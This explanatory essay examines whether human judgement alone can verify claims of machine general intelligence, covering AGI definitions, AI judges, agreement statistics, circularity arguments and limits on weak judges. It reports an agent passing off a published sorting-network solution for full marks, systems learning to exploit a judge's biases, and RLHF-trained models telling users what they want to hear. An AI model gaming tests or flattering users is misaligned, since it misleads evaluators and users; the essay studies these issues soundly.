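# Can human judgement alone verify machine intelligence? The dispute over using AI to validate AI

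## What is being verified, and who or what can do the verifying

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means an AI system with roughly the breadth of human intellectual ability. Several companies want to build one, and when a company says it has succeeded, someone has to check the claim. People disagree about who should do this, and especially about whether AI systems may take part.

One such claim came on 3 September 2026, when the American company OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Its president, Greg Brockman, closed the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). His other remarks were more hedged. Forlini's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (2026) reports that he called it "not unreasonable" to feel that the era had begun. In Stratechery's *An Interview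 with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he guessed that most people's threshold lay around the previous model, Astra or the next one. He thought Astra qualified, but left it "up to the reader to decide", a remark that The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) quotes from the Washington Post.

A reader who took up that invitation would have had little information to work with. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also announced that AGI had arrived with Astra, although he had already said in March that it was here (Kahn, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*). Neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold, as the research association AGI Society points out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). No public body was responsible for confirming the claim either.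 The American government looked at Astra before release under a voluntary scheme that gives it no power to withhold approval, and the European Commission's powers begin only once a model is on the market, as The Next Web explains.

Some hold that only people can verify a claim about machine intelligence, because an AI judge may share the errors of the system it grades. Others reply that people are slow, easy to mislead and increasingly outmatched, so they will need machines to help. The strength of each argument depends a good deal on what is being verified.

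### An answer, a score and a claim

The smallest thing to check is a single answer. Days after the Astra launch, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A computer can check the proof line by line, but that doesn't establish what Astra can do. OpenAI says a more capable internal model found the proof, and Astra formalised and verified the result. AGI Society points out that abilities spread over several systems are not necessarily abilities of the one that a company is calling AGI.

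A score that combines many answers can mislead even when every answer is right. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, describe a task that asked an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools) for an efficient sorting network, a fixed series of comparisons that puts a list in order. The task text identified a publicly documented best solution with 60 comparisons. The agent submitted the published construction, the record of its work contained no sign of an independent search, and the grader gave it full marks. The answer was correct, but it was almost no evidence that the agent can discover algorithms.

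Shao and colleagues call the missing property protocol validity. A score supports a claim about a capability only if the test keeps that capability necessary for success. They measure how much a shortcut inflates an agent's score by subtracting its score on the task without the shortcut from its score with it. In the pairs they compared, the difference ranged from 0.45 to 1.00, where the sorting agent's full marks were 1.0. Because this comparison requires a shortcut, the range shows how large the inflation can be but not how common it is.

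The claim that a system is generally intelligent goes beyond any test score. Validating it means showing that the test results support it, which requires an argument about which abilities matter and whether the tests cover them. Grading more answers does not supply that argument. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, says in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* that a high score establishes strong performance on that benchmark but cannot by itself show that a system has crossed into a different category of intelligence. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told the same outlet that ARC-AGI-3, the set of unfamiliar puzzle games Brockman had pointed to, measures one part of intelligence, and that there will probably never be a single test for general intelligence. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the games, reports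 a nearly perfect best score in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* but states that it is not claiming Astra is AGI.

### Four arrangements

Who or what does the checking? Nearly every proposal comes down to one of four arrangements, or to a mixture of them.

- People alone (human-only validation). People set the tasks, judge the answers and reach the verdict without help from AI.
- An AI judge. A language model scores or ranks another system's output. The research literature calls this "LLM-as-a-judge", LLM being short for large language model.
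- People with machine help (machine-assisted validation). People still reach the verdict, but AI or other software helps them get there, for instance by pointing out possible errors in a long answer.
- A deterministic checker. A program applies fixed rules and exercises no judgement. Answer keys, software tests and proof checkers all belong here.

A deterministic checker is a machine but not an AI judge, and arguments about "machines checking machines" go wrong when they treat the two as the same. An AI judge forms something like an opinion, which a fluent wrong answer can sway, whereas a proof checker rejects a false step however well it reads. A proof checker can still have a bug or a rule that doesn't capture what its writers meant, but people can look for those faults by reading the rules. Objecting to AI grading AI is therefore not a reason to object to an answer key. However, a deterministic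 checker works only where somebody can write down in advance what counts as right, which is feasible for arithmetic and hopeless for whether a research plan is any good.

In the Stratechery interview, Brockman describes how OpenAI used one of its models to help design a chip. With about a month to go, the model had produced a batch of optimisations. The team knew from its verification process that they were correct, but nobody had yet worked out what they did. The team chose to spend the month collecting more of them and read the work afterwards, when many turned out to be ideas already on its own list. It had therefore known the optimisations were correct about a month before anyone understood them, and in this case no harm followed. Brockman presents hardware as a special case, because the team writes its designs to make verification possible, and he adds that people must still understand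 and answer for what they build.

In practice, evaluations mix different kinds of verifier. On ARC-AGI-3, a program runs the games and counts the moves, but people chose the games, and ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play them to find out how many moves a person needs. Shao and colleagues use an AI judge to decide whether an agent took a shortcut, and the judge must cite the place in the record that shows it. Fixed rules then reject any citation to an event, file or line that does not exist. This removes invented evidence, but it helps less when the judge cites a real line and misreads it.

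### Turing's game

The oldest well-known proposal relies on human judgement alone. In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing replaced the question of whether machines can think, which he found too ill-defined to answer, with a game. A human judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, sees neither, and must decide which is which. If the judge cannot reliably tell them apart, the machine passes. Turing called this the imitation game, but most people now call it the Turing test. Much of its appeal is that the judge needs no answer key or theory of intelligence. However, the judge detects only likeness to a person, and a machine can converse like a person without matching people at much else. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 passed decisively in 2025, and *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, in Scientific American, observes that the result barely made the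 news.

### Three definitions, three verdicts

Turing used a test in place of a definition of machine intelligence. Nobody has found a replacement that everyone accepts, and the definitions now in use require different evidence.

OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Checking a system against that definition would require a list of the work that counts, some way to weight it, and evidence that the system does most of it better than people do. Johnson objects in Information Age that economic value depends on wages, regulation and what societies choose to reward. If she is right, the verdict on a system could change without any change to the system. Small differences in wording also matter. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) presents the economic definition alongside a similar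 one, common in expert surveys, that sets a lower bar because it requires only that a machine carry out most professions at least as well as a typical human.

A second definition is based on cognitive ability rather than jobs. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires a system to match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition based on more than a century of ability tests, and gives each ability 10% of the total score. A score of 100% means AGI. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Both scored zero for long-term memory storage, the capacity to keep learning new things and retain them. Those models are now old, and their scores are no guide to Astra. The scoring structure matters more here, because a system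 with a zero in one ability cannot score above 90%, however well it does on the other nine. Hendrycks and colleagues also say that anyone can assess the tasks by hand, so people alone could in principle apply the definition.

François Chollet, who devised the ARC tests, defines a system's intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) as its efficiency at acquiring skill over a range of tasks, taking into account what it knew at the start, how much experience it had and how far the new tasks differ from the old. He does not count skill itself as intelligence, because a developer can make a system very good at any number of tasks by giving it unlimited built-in knowledge or practice, and the system can still fail at a new one. ARC Prize accordingly defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and measures how many moves a system takes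 as well as whether it wins.

A system could do most office work better than the people now doing it, but forget everything it learns at the end of each session and have needed thousands of times more practice than a person to reach that level. People who agree on all these facts could still disagree about whether it is AGI, because definitions differ. It may well be AGI by the Charter, if office work makes up enough of the economy. It is not AGI by Hendrycks and colleagues' measure, and it is a long way off by Chollet's.

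Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, applied a version of this exercise to the stylised claim that current AI systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held under a definition based on performance but failed under definitions based on a ladder of capabilities, a psychological profile and skill acquisition. It could not be judged under an economic definition without evidence of machines replacing labour. The evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, and one person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so the individual verdicts are weak evidence today, but the finding that they differed by definition is more durable.

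Researchers disagree even about whether general intelligence has already arrived. In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Musser reports two opposing views. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google argues that the first large language models were already general, if barely articulate, and that how able a system is should be treated separately from how general it is; a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. Joscha Bach, a pioneer of AGI research, says that a truly intelligent system would learn much better than people do from far less reading. Phrases like "human-level" are also underspecified because, as *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) notes, there is no standard set of tasks, no agreed way of combining abilities and no fixed allowance of resources for comparing a machine with "a human".

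Whoever checks a claim of AGI, person or machine, has to be told which definition to apply. That choice partly determines whether people, machines or both can do the checking, because a program can count moves in a game but cannot decide what work is worth.

### Ground truth and agreement

Judges need testing too. The usual method is to give the judge a set of labelled answers and measure how often it agrees with the labels, which researchers call the ground truth. In most studies human experts supply the labels, and experts make mistakes. Suppose they label 100 answers as right or wrong and mislabel 10. A judge that makes no mistakes will match only 90 of the labels, while a judge that makes exactly the same mistakes as the experts will match all 100. Such a test cannot show that a judge is better than the experts unless an independent check, such as a proof checker, later shows who was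 right.

Raw agreement has another weakness, which is that some of it comes from luck. If nearly all the answers in a set are good, two raters who each say "good" most of the time will often agree without looking at anything. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, takes that part out:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement depends on how often each rater uses each label. Suppose two raters each mark about 82% of the answers as correct. By chance alone, they would both say "correct" on about 67% of items and both say "incorrect" on about 3%, for a total of 70%. If they actually agree on 80%, kappa is (0.80 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70), or 0.33. Their agreement is only a third of the way from chance to perfect, which is much less impressive than "80% agreement" sounds. If each rater had marked half the answers as correct,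 chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 80% would give a kappa of 0.60. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance.

Kappa corrects only for agreement expected by chance. If two raters have the same blind spot, they agree on items they both get wrong, and this raises kappa just as agreeing on correct verdicts does.

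## Arguments for a human verdict and the charge of circularity

People usually supply the labels against which researchers test an AI judge, so most evaluations involve some human judgement. Some authors want much more. Adam Rodman and colleagues argued in *NEJM AI* in 2025 that tests of medical AI need grounding in extensive human validation. Under that requirement, a machine could still run and mark a test once people had shown that its marks were trustworthy, although the paper's title, *When It Comes to Benchmarks, Humans Are the Only Way*, sounds like a call to exclude machines altogether.

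Four different arguments lead to demands of this kind. People often run them together, although they do not all support the same arrangement.

### People as the reference standard

A claim of AGI compares a machine with people, so whoever checks it has to know what people can do. People seem well placed to recognise human-level ability, so on this view they should give the verdict.

The comparison does require human performance as the standard, but people don't have to judge the result. If a runner races a horse, the runner sets the time to beat and a stopwatch can decide who won. ARC Prize's games already work roughly this way.

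The argument therefore depends on people being reliable at recognising general intelligence. The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), gave two reasons to doubt this. Judges may be chauvinist, and reject an intelligent machine because its style of thought seems machine-like. They may also be gullible. Block's example is a program of about 200 lines that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s to imitate a psychiatrist. It looked for key words, so that "My father is afraid of everybody" produced a stock question about the user's father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Anyone who set out to probe the program soon saw through it. Block concludes that a judge's verdict depends partly on the judge's suspicion and knowledge of machines, both of which can change even if the machine does not.

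### Independence from the system under test

Another argument is that a check adds information only if the checker can be right when the system is wrong. AI systems tend to learn from overlapping data by similar methods, so one may well repeat another's mistakes. People learn about the world differently, so they should catch errors that an AI judge would miss.

Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong. A judge that misses a fifth of wrong answers at random will pass 20 of them. If the judge instead shares the misconceptions behind half of the errors, it will pass all 50 of those and a fifth of the other 50, for a total of 60. That is three times as many errors, and no one could detect the increase from the judge's verdicts alone.

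The argument for a human verdict depends on the empirical premise that people's errors overlap less with a machine's than another machine's errors do. This will not hold everywhere. *Position*, a paper on making AI reliable (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), cites findings that larger models are better at picking up human falsehoods from their training data. A human judge who believes the same falsehood will accept it too.

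A judge can also lack independence by having a stake in the result. Max Rollwage (2025), in *The promise and perils of AI in health care*, objects that when companies write their own test scenarios, nobody can verify whether the cases are representative or happen to favour the company's model. The same objection would apply to an all-human panel of the developer's employees. Independence is also not enough by itself, since a coin toss is independent of every AI system but useless for judging them. The argument therefore supports using a competent judge that has no stake in the result and makes different errors from the system being judged. That judge could be a proof checker, or even another AI if someone could show that its mistakes were different enough.

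### Calibration against something outside the judge

One argument for a human verdict is that an AI judge should be tested on answers of known quality before anyone trusts it, just as a new set of scales should be tested with a known weight. For open-ended work, such as medical advice, only human experts can say which answers are good, so human judgement has to come first.

Rollwage, a health care executive, calls HealthBench circular. OpenAI's set of 5,000 medical scenarios uses an AI grader to mark the answers, and he objects that this means trusting the grader's ability to evaluate before anyone has proved it safe to do so. His objection is weaker for HealthBench than for some other benchmarks, because OpenAI had physicians write the marking criteria and compared the grader's marks with physicians' own. It still holds for any AI judge without such a comparison.

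The more a judge has to decide, the more calibration it needs. *AgentClinic* describes a simulated clinic in which language models play the doctor, the patient and a moderator who decides whether the diagnosis is right. The paper lists the AI moderator as a possible limitation, but the moderator was given the correct diagnosis. Matching an answer to a known diagnosis leaves far less room for error than deciding whether advice is good.

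Testing an AI assistant with simulated users, without checking them against real people, can make the assistant look more useful to the public than it is. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), a randomised study, gave real participants medical scenarios and an AI assistant to consult, then repeated the exercise with language models playing the participants. In 300 simulated conversations, the models chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, better on average than the real participants. Their results also varied little. In 26 of 30 sets of ten attempts, they chose the right course of action every time or never. Scenarios that were easy for the models were not reliably easy for people. The regression coefficient linking their scores was between 0.20 and 0.33, with wide margins of error, whereas it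 would have been 1 if the scores had moved together exactly.

This is a strong argument for starting with people, but it does not show that machines must stay out afterwards. Rollwage says that only human experts can provide the ground truth "at this stage". Harvard Medicine describes a division of labour in which clinicians choose the task, create the data for scoring models and set the performance a model must reach before clinical testing, while computer scientists make sure that the benchmark tests models rigorously. Both proposals let people decide what counts as good without requiring them to mark every answer.

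### Someone who answers for the verdict

The last argument concerns accountability rather than accuracy. A verdict that a system has reached general intelligence could affect investors, contracts and laws. The people affected can reasonably demand an explanation, and want someone to bear the consequences if the verdict was careless. Nobody can sue a language model or strike it off a professional register, so a person must give the verdict.

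Liu and colleagues describe this as a difference between correctness and accountability. They argue that even if an AI system could verify its own outputs perfectly, high-stakes work would still need someone who understands the content and accepts responsibility for its use. This argument would hold even if AI judges made fewer mistakes than people, but because it doesn't depend on human accuracy, it gives no reason to expect the human verdict to be right.

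Answerability also requires more than a signature. Duke Health's *Comment* lists four conditions that Davy van de Sande and two colleagues set for meaningful oversight of medical AI by a clinician: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge its recommendations and the practical ability to intervene. These conditions apply just as easily to anyone verifying a claim of AGI. Even a senior expert given one afternoon to approve 10,000 answers would not have enough time to assess them. Machine help might be the only way for that expert to meet the conditions, in which case answerability becomes an argument for machine-assisted validation.

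Liu and colleagues similarly describe AI checking and human validation as complementary, with AI flagging doubtful outputs for people to review. To reduce the effort involved, they want people to record their validations so that others can reuse them. For example, after one senior engineer checks a claim about software, the next 99 developers can see who checked it and within what limits.

### Three kinds of circularity

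Critics of AI judges often reject the whole practice as circular, and the title of a 2025 paper on benchmarks, "Don't Let AI be its Own Judge", sounds like a slogan. "Circular" can mean three different faults, each of which depends on different facts.

The plainest case is a model that grades its own answers. This is a fault only if whatever led the model to a wrong answer also leads it to approve that answer, as often happens. One common method of self-checking samples many answers to the same question and takes the most frequent. Liu and colleagues point out that this finds only the errors a model makes inconsistently, because an error learned in training turns up in every sample. Models' reports of their own confidence are not a reliable substitute. In 2024 research cited by Liu and colleagues, ranges that models gave as 99% certain contained the true answer only 65% of the time. But checking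 an answer can be much easier than producing it. Multiplying proposed prime factors together is far easier than finding the factors of a large number, so a model that guesses badly at the factors may still recognise a correct guess.

Using a different model as judge helps if the two models make different mistakes. Anyone who objects to this therefore needs evidence that the models make the same errors more often than by chance, and that they do so on the items that decide the verdict. Experiments have found correlated errors between models, as well as self-preference in AI judges. But correlated errors alone are not a reason to prefer human judges, because some questions are hard for everybody. If human experts miss the same items, replacing the AI judge with them gains nothing. The useful comparison is between the errors the AI judge shares with the system and those the experts share with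 it.

A developer can also use the judge's feedback to build or train a system. Suppose a judge overrates long answers, and training rewards whatever the judge scores highly. The system will learn to write at length, and its scores will rise whether or not its answers improve, even if nobody intends to cheat. This spoils the verdict only if the training exploits the judge's errors as well as its sound judgements, and the final verdict comes from that judge or one with the same weaknesses.

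Human judges can just as easily be the source of that signal. Developers commonly train chatbots on people's preferences between pairs of answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Liu and colleagues report that models trained this way still tend to tell users what they want to hear. A human panel that judges such a system by how good its answers seem relies on much the same signal used to train it. Excluding AI from the panel doesn't solve this problem; the panel would have to judge by something the training did not reward, such as whether the answers turn out to be true.

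### Alston's circle and Yampolskiy's regress

The philosopher William Alston gave the standard account of what is wrong with using a source of belief to establish its own reliability, in *Epistemic Circularity* (1986) and later in *The Reliability of Sense Perception* (1993). An argument is logically circular when its conclusion is among its premises. Alston described a less obvious fault, epistemic circularity, in which the premises do not include the conclusion, but nobody can be justified in accepting them without relying on the source whose reliability the conclusion asserts.

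His main example is a track-record argument for trusting the senses. It looks to me as if there is a cup on the table, or as if it is raining, and each time I find that I was right. After enough of these cases, I conclude that my senses are reliable. But I used my senses to check each case. An AI judge can acquire a perfect record in the same way if it confirms its own verdicts.

Alston thought that if the senses are in fact reliable, such an argument has justified premises and can lead a person to a justified belief in its conclusion. But the argument cannot separate reliable sources from unreliable ones. A crystal-ball gazer could pass the same test by using each vision both as the belief under test and as its confirmation. Alston also argued that nobody can establish the reliability of basic sources such as perception without this kind of circularity. He still thought it reasonable to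 keep using established ways of forming beliefs unless there is reason to distrust them.

Human judgement therefore has some circularity too. But people cannot check perception without relying on perception, whereas they can compare an AI judge with experts, answer keys or later events. Where those checks are available, the circularity of trusting the judge's own record is avoidable.

Roman Yampolskiy's *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (2016) describes a chain of verifiers rather than a circle. He defines a verifier as anything that checks a proof step by step, including people, the mathematical community, programs, combinations of these and hypothetical superintelligent machines. Any verifier can make a mistake, so another has to check it, and that one needs checking too. He quotes Cristian Calude and colleagues, who observe that one eventually runs out of agents and that all of them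 could have been wrong. One way to stop the chain is to accept some verifier without justification, like an axiom. Another is to let a verifier check itself, but an error could make it report that it is correct, and Gödel's incompleteness theorems limit what a formal system can prove about itself.

Yampolskiy concludes that nobody can verify mathematics, software or AI with complete certainty. More checking raises the probability that a result is correct, but the gain depends on the checkers being independent. If each of three checkers misses a given flaw one time in ten, and their failures are unrelated, all three miss it one time in a thousand. If they always fail together, all three miss it one time in ten, the same rate as a single checker.

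Yampolskiy's reasoning about the regress applies to every verifier, although the regress is sometimes offered as a reason to distrust AI judges in particular, and he does call AI unverifiable. He notes that a chain of checks typically ends with a single person, whose internal workings cannot be verified with current technology and may never be verifiable. The practical question is how much confidence a given chain deserves, and Yampolskiy thinks probabilistic checking can provide as much assurance as people are willing to commit resources to. A person at the end of the chain can answer for the result but can still be wrong.

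### Can people break the circle?

Defenders of AI judges can point out that humans also check other humans. Senior doctors examine junior doctors, and mathematicians referee one another's papers. These checks are far from perfect, and Yampolskiy cites an estimate that at least a third of mathematical publications contain errors. The comparison is a good reply to anyone who thinks circularity begins when machines do the judging, but it doesn't show that any AI judge is reliable. It also leaves out how often real-world results correct human judgement. A doctor who is wrong about a treatment may see patients fail to recover, which is why Rollwage's final test of a medical tool is a clinical trial rather than a panel's opinion. The important difference between verdicts is whether anything can contradict them, and results can contradict some AI verdicts too. If an AI judge approves a computer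 program and the program crashes, the judge was wrong.

A more ambitious reply draws on the history of instruments. People once judged temperature by touch. They built thermometers that agreed with touch in clear cases, marked the scale at points anyone could recognise, such as melting ice and boiling water, and came to trust the thermometer over the hand. An instrument can therefore be more accurate than the people who calibrate it. Proof checkers have followed a similar path. Yampolskiy reports that people believe them to be more accurate than human mathematicians, and they can check proofs too long for anyone to read. He also quotes the mathematician William Thurston, who thought people were poor at checking formal correctness but good at finding potential weaknesses in a proof, so proof checkers have not entirely replaced human judgement.

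The thermometer analogy fits a language model less well. People can trust a thermometer between and beyond its marked points because its liquid expands in a regular way that physicists understand and can test by other means. There is no comparable basis for trusting an AI judge. Leon Bergen, a linguist and computer scientist at the University of California San Diego, told Erika Johnson, who writes for the university, that researchers have built highly capable systems but "do not understand why we were successful". An AI judge that agrees with experts on easy cases may also be right on hard ones, but nobody can yet work out from the model's construction whether it will be.

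Testing an AI judge against human labels breaks the circle, because the evidence for the judge's reliability then comes from outside the judge. If it matches a panel of experts on 95% of a fresh set of answers, there is good reason to use it on further answers of the same kind, and Rollwage's complaint loses its force for those answers.

Much depends, though, on what counts as "of the same kind". Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, describe a 2025 experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. The two groups often reached the same classifications but relied on systematically different criteria. When the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models tended to answer confidently. A test made up mostly of clear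 cases would have shown good agreement without revealing this difference. The experiment used earlier models, and newer ones may handle doubt better, but matching answers can still hide different ways of judging.

Critics reply that human labels exist only where people can still tell right from wrong. Suppose experts can reliably grade undergraduate and doctoral problems, and an AI judge agrees with them on both. A company then claims that its system does research beyond the ability of any living expert. The labels answer the charge of circularity for the easier problems, but there are none for that research, so nobody has tested the judge on the work where its verdict is most wanted.

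How much this matters depends on the definition of AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues require a system to match a well-educated adult, and some expert can nearly always grade the tasks that involves. If AGI instead means outperforming people at most valuable work, more of the tasks lack known correct answers. Even then, some results are easy to check though hard to find, and others can be judged by whether they work in practice.

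The rejoinder also doesn't support human-only validation. If people cannot tell whether an answer is right, they can supply neither a label nor a trustworthy verdict. The rejoinder supports the conclusion that nobody can yet verify such a claim. Verifying one would require some way for a weaker judge to check a stronger system.

### Is behaviour enough?

All of these arguments assume that a competent judge could reach the right verdict by looking at what a system does. In the Nature commentary *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) defend that assumption and conclude that general intelligence has already arrived. They write that when we assess other people, "we do not attempt to peer inside their heads" (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*) but rely on conversation, problem-solving and other behaviour. They argue that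 no single test is decisive but the evidence accumulates, and they see no reason to hold machines to a stricter standard.

Chen and colleagues sort their evidence into three tiers, which Erika Johnson summarises. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second is expert performance, such as gold medals at academic olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields. The third is superhuman performance, such as revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which few people achieve. In February 2026, Chen and colleagues judged that the leading language models had met the first two. Their method doesn't require a human judge, since much of an olympiad paper can be marked against an answer key.

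People can still disagree about what the method should include. Chen and colleagues' definition requires a system to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, but they treat the demand for a body as anthropocentric bias. Daniel Story replied on Daily Nous that their definition is itself anthropocentric, and that a disembodied alien could be highly intelligent yet fail to meet it if motor control is one of the human abilities that count.

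Eryk Salvaggio's *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (2026) argues that it is circular to use the same tests to build a system and to evaluate it. Turing's game treated human-like language as a sign of thought. Engineers then set out to produce human-like language, so a system that produces it shows that they succeeded but tells us little about whether the system thinks. The same problem arises when a system is trained on signals from the judge that evaluates it, and in this case the judges are people.

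The objection is strongest where a person's impression is the criterion. In a 2025 Turing test that Erika Johnson mentions, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, much more often than they chose the actual humans. A machine that seems more human than humans has probably learned what impresses judges. The objection is weaker where the result doesn't depend on an impression. A developer can train a system on old olympiad problems, but its answers to new ones still have to be right. Salvaggio accepts this for programming, where code either runs or doesn't, and a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that can. He denies only that such success is evidence of a mind.

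Block's 1981 paper contains the classic argument that no amount of behaviour could show that a machine is intelligent. He imagines programmers who write down every possible conversation of up to an hour in which one party's replies are all sensible, and a machine that stores the list. When the judge types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. After the judge's second remark, it looks for a conversation that begins with all three lines so far, and so on until the hour is up. The machine would pass Turing's test by looking up its replies. Block concludes that it has no intelligence, and that any intelligence on display belongs to the programmers.

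He concludes from this that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the kind of processing that produces it, a thesis he calls psychologism. It rules out only some kinds of processing, such as looking up a stored reply, and does not require machines to think as people do. Block imagines Martians who trade with us and write for our journals, but whose psychological mechanisms turn out to be quite different from ours. He says it would be crude chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent.

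No one could build Block's machine. If a judge chose among only 1,000 sensible remarks at each turn, a conversation with 30 turns could go 10<sup>90</sup> ways, and the observable universe contains about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, who uses a similar look-up table against Chen and colleagues on Daily Nous, replies that the example shows correct outputs do not guarantee intelligence, whether or not anyone can build the table. That seems right as a point about what intelligence is, but size matters a great deal to someone checking a real system, because it rules out the simple table as an explanation of long and varied success. Smaller shortcuts remain possible. Like Block's machine, the agent that submitted a published sorting network as its own solution gave an answer that someone else had already worked out.

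Not all philosophers accept the argument. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to it, places the fault in the machine's linguistic behaviour rather than its internal processes. If that is correct, behaviour could still be the right thing to judge, provided the judge looks at enough of it.

Maudlin also answers the complaint that machines face a double standard. A shopper can recognise fruit at a glance, but not after learning that many people have been making fake fruit. Knowing where an object came from rightly changes how much its appearance proves. In the same way, he argues, it isn't bias to draw a weaker conclusion from a computer's behaviour than from the same behaviour in an unaided person. Quattrociocchi and colleagues make a related point with pigeons, which learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, even when the pictures were new to them. Few would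 credit the birds with everything a person brings to the same task. Behaviour still counts as evidence in both examples, but its weight depends on which other explanations remain open, and a careful tester can rule out some of them with unfamiliar tasks.

If Block is right, human-only validation faces some difficulty. Someone who reads a transcript sees outputs, just as an AI judge does, and has no special access to the processing behind them. Even describing those outputs can involve assumptions about that processing. In a later essay, Block remarks that a series of movements may be a throw if it has one mental cause and a dance to get rid of ants if it has another. Similarly, a judge who reports that a system "worked out" an answer has assumed something about how the system produced it. To check that assumption, someone would have to examine the inside of the model, which consists of billions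 of numbers that no person can interpret without software.

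## Mathematical results on what a weaker judge can establish

Suppose a system answers 100 questions and gets 20 wrong, so its true accuracy is 80%. A judge marks the answers and accepts every right one. If the judge misses 20% of the errors, it also accepts 4 wrong answers and reports an accuracy of 84%. If it misses 60% of them, perhaps because it learned the same misconceptions as the system, it accepts 12 wrong answers and reports 92%. A system with a true accuracy of 90% and a judge that misses 20% of errors would also produce a score of 92%, so the tester cannot tell the two cases apart from the score alone.

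If a judge inflated every system's score by the same amount, it would still rank the systems correctly. But it may share more errors with one system than with another. Suppose a rival system answers 85 of 100 questions correctly and the judge misses only 20% of the rival's 15 errors. The judge then gives the rival 88%, below the weaker system's 92%.

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) describes a worse case. A judge marks answers to 100 true-or-false questions by comparing them with its own, of which 80 are right. One system gets the same 80 right and 5 more, while a better system gets those 80 and 15 more. A system loses a mark whenever it is right and the judge is wrong. The first system therefore scores 95, for the 80 questions that both got right and the 15 that both got wrong, and the better system scores only 85. Among systems that correctly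 answer every question the judge does, the ranking is exactly backwards. The paper reports a milder version of this when Llama 3 70B marked ten leading models of July 2024 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Llama was right on 79% of the questions, but its marks put the models in a very different order from the true one.

A judge that agrees with the truth on 90% of answers can still inflate or deflate a system's score by up to 10 points, so two systems must be more than 20 points apart to guarantee that the judge ranks them correctly. The best systems often differ by only a few points. To guarantee their order without further assumptions, the judge would need to agree with the truth on more than 99% of each system's answers.

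### How many human labels a judge can save

The usual remedy is to have experts mark a random sample and use it to measure the judge's bias. Suppose the judge marks 100,000 answers and scores 92% of them as correct. Experts mark 1,000 of the same answers and find that the judge's score on those was 12 points too high, so the corrected score is 80%. This method is unbiased, meaning it is right on average whatever the judge's faults. But a different 1,000 answers would have given a slightly different correction, and having the judge mark another million would not make the correction any more precise.

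Dorner and colleagues asked how many expert labels such a correction can save. In their setting every answer is either right or wrong, the judge accepts or rejects it, and the experts' labels are correct. The experts mark a random sample, and the tester knows nothing else about how the judge errs. Dorner and colleagues proved that the saving then depends on the correlation ρ between the judge's verdicts and the truth. With the best possible unbiased method, each expert label does the work of at most

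1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels. Their main theorem adds one assumption, which is that the judge agrees with the truth at least half the time but no more often than the system is right. In that case ρ² is at most 1/2, and each label does the work of at most two. The judge can halve the number of human labels but can do no better.

The limit arises because at least half of such a judge's rejections are false alarms. The judge's agreement with the truth counts the right answers it accepts and the wrong answers it rejects. The system's accuracy counts all the right answers, whether the judge accepts or rejects them. If the agreement is no higher than the accuracy, the judge must reject at least as many right answers as wrong ones. For a judge that does better than chance, ρ² is at most the share of rejections that are correct multiplied by the share of errors caught. The first share is at most 1/2 and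 the second is at most 1, so ρ² cannot exceed 1/2.

Suppose a tester without a judge would need 1,000 expert labels to measure the accuracy of an 80% accurate system precisely enough. With a judge no more accurate than the system, the tester still needs at least 500 labels, and usually far more. For example, a judge that catches 10 of the 20 errors in every 100 answers but also rejects 10 of the 80 right answers is correct 80% of the time, yet the tester still needs about 860 labels.

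The theorem does not cover a judge that accepts every right answer and misses 20% or 60% of the errors. Such a judge is correct on 96% or 88% of answers, which makes it more accurate than the system, at 80%. The formula for the saving still applies, and by it the tester needs about 240 labels with the judge that misses 20% of errors and about 650 with the one that misses 60%. A judge that shares more of the system's errors is therefore much less useful, even if it never rejects a right answer.

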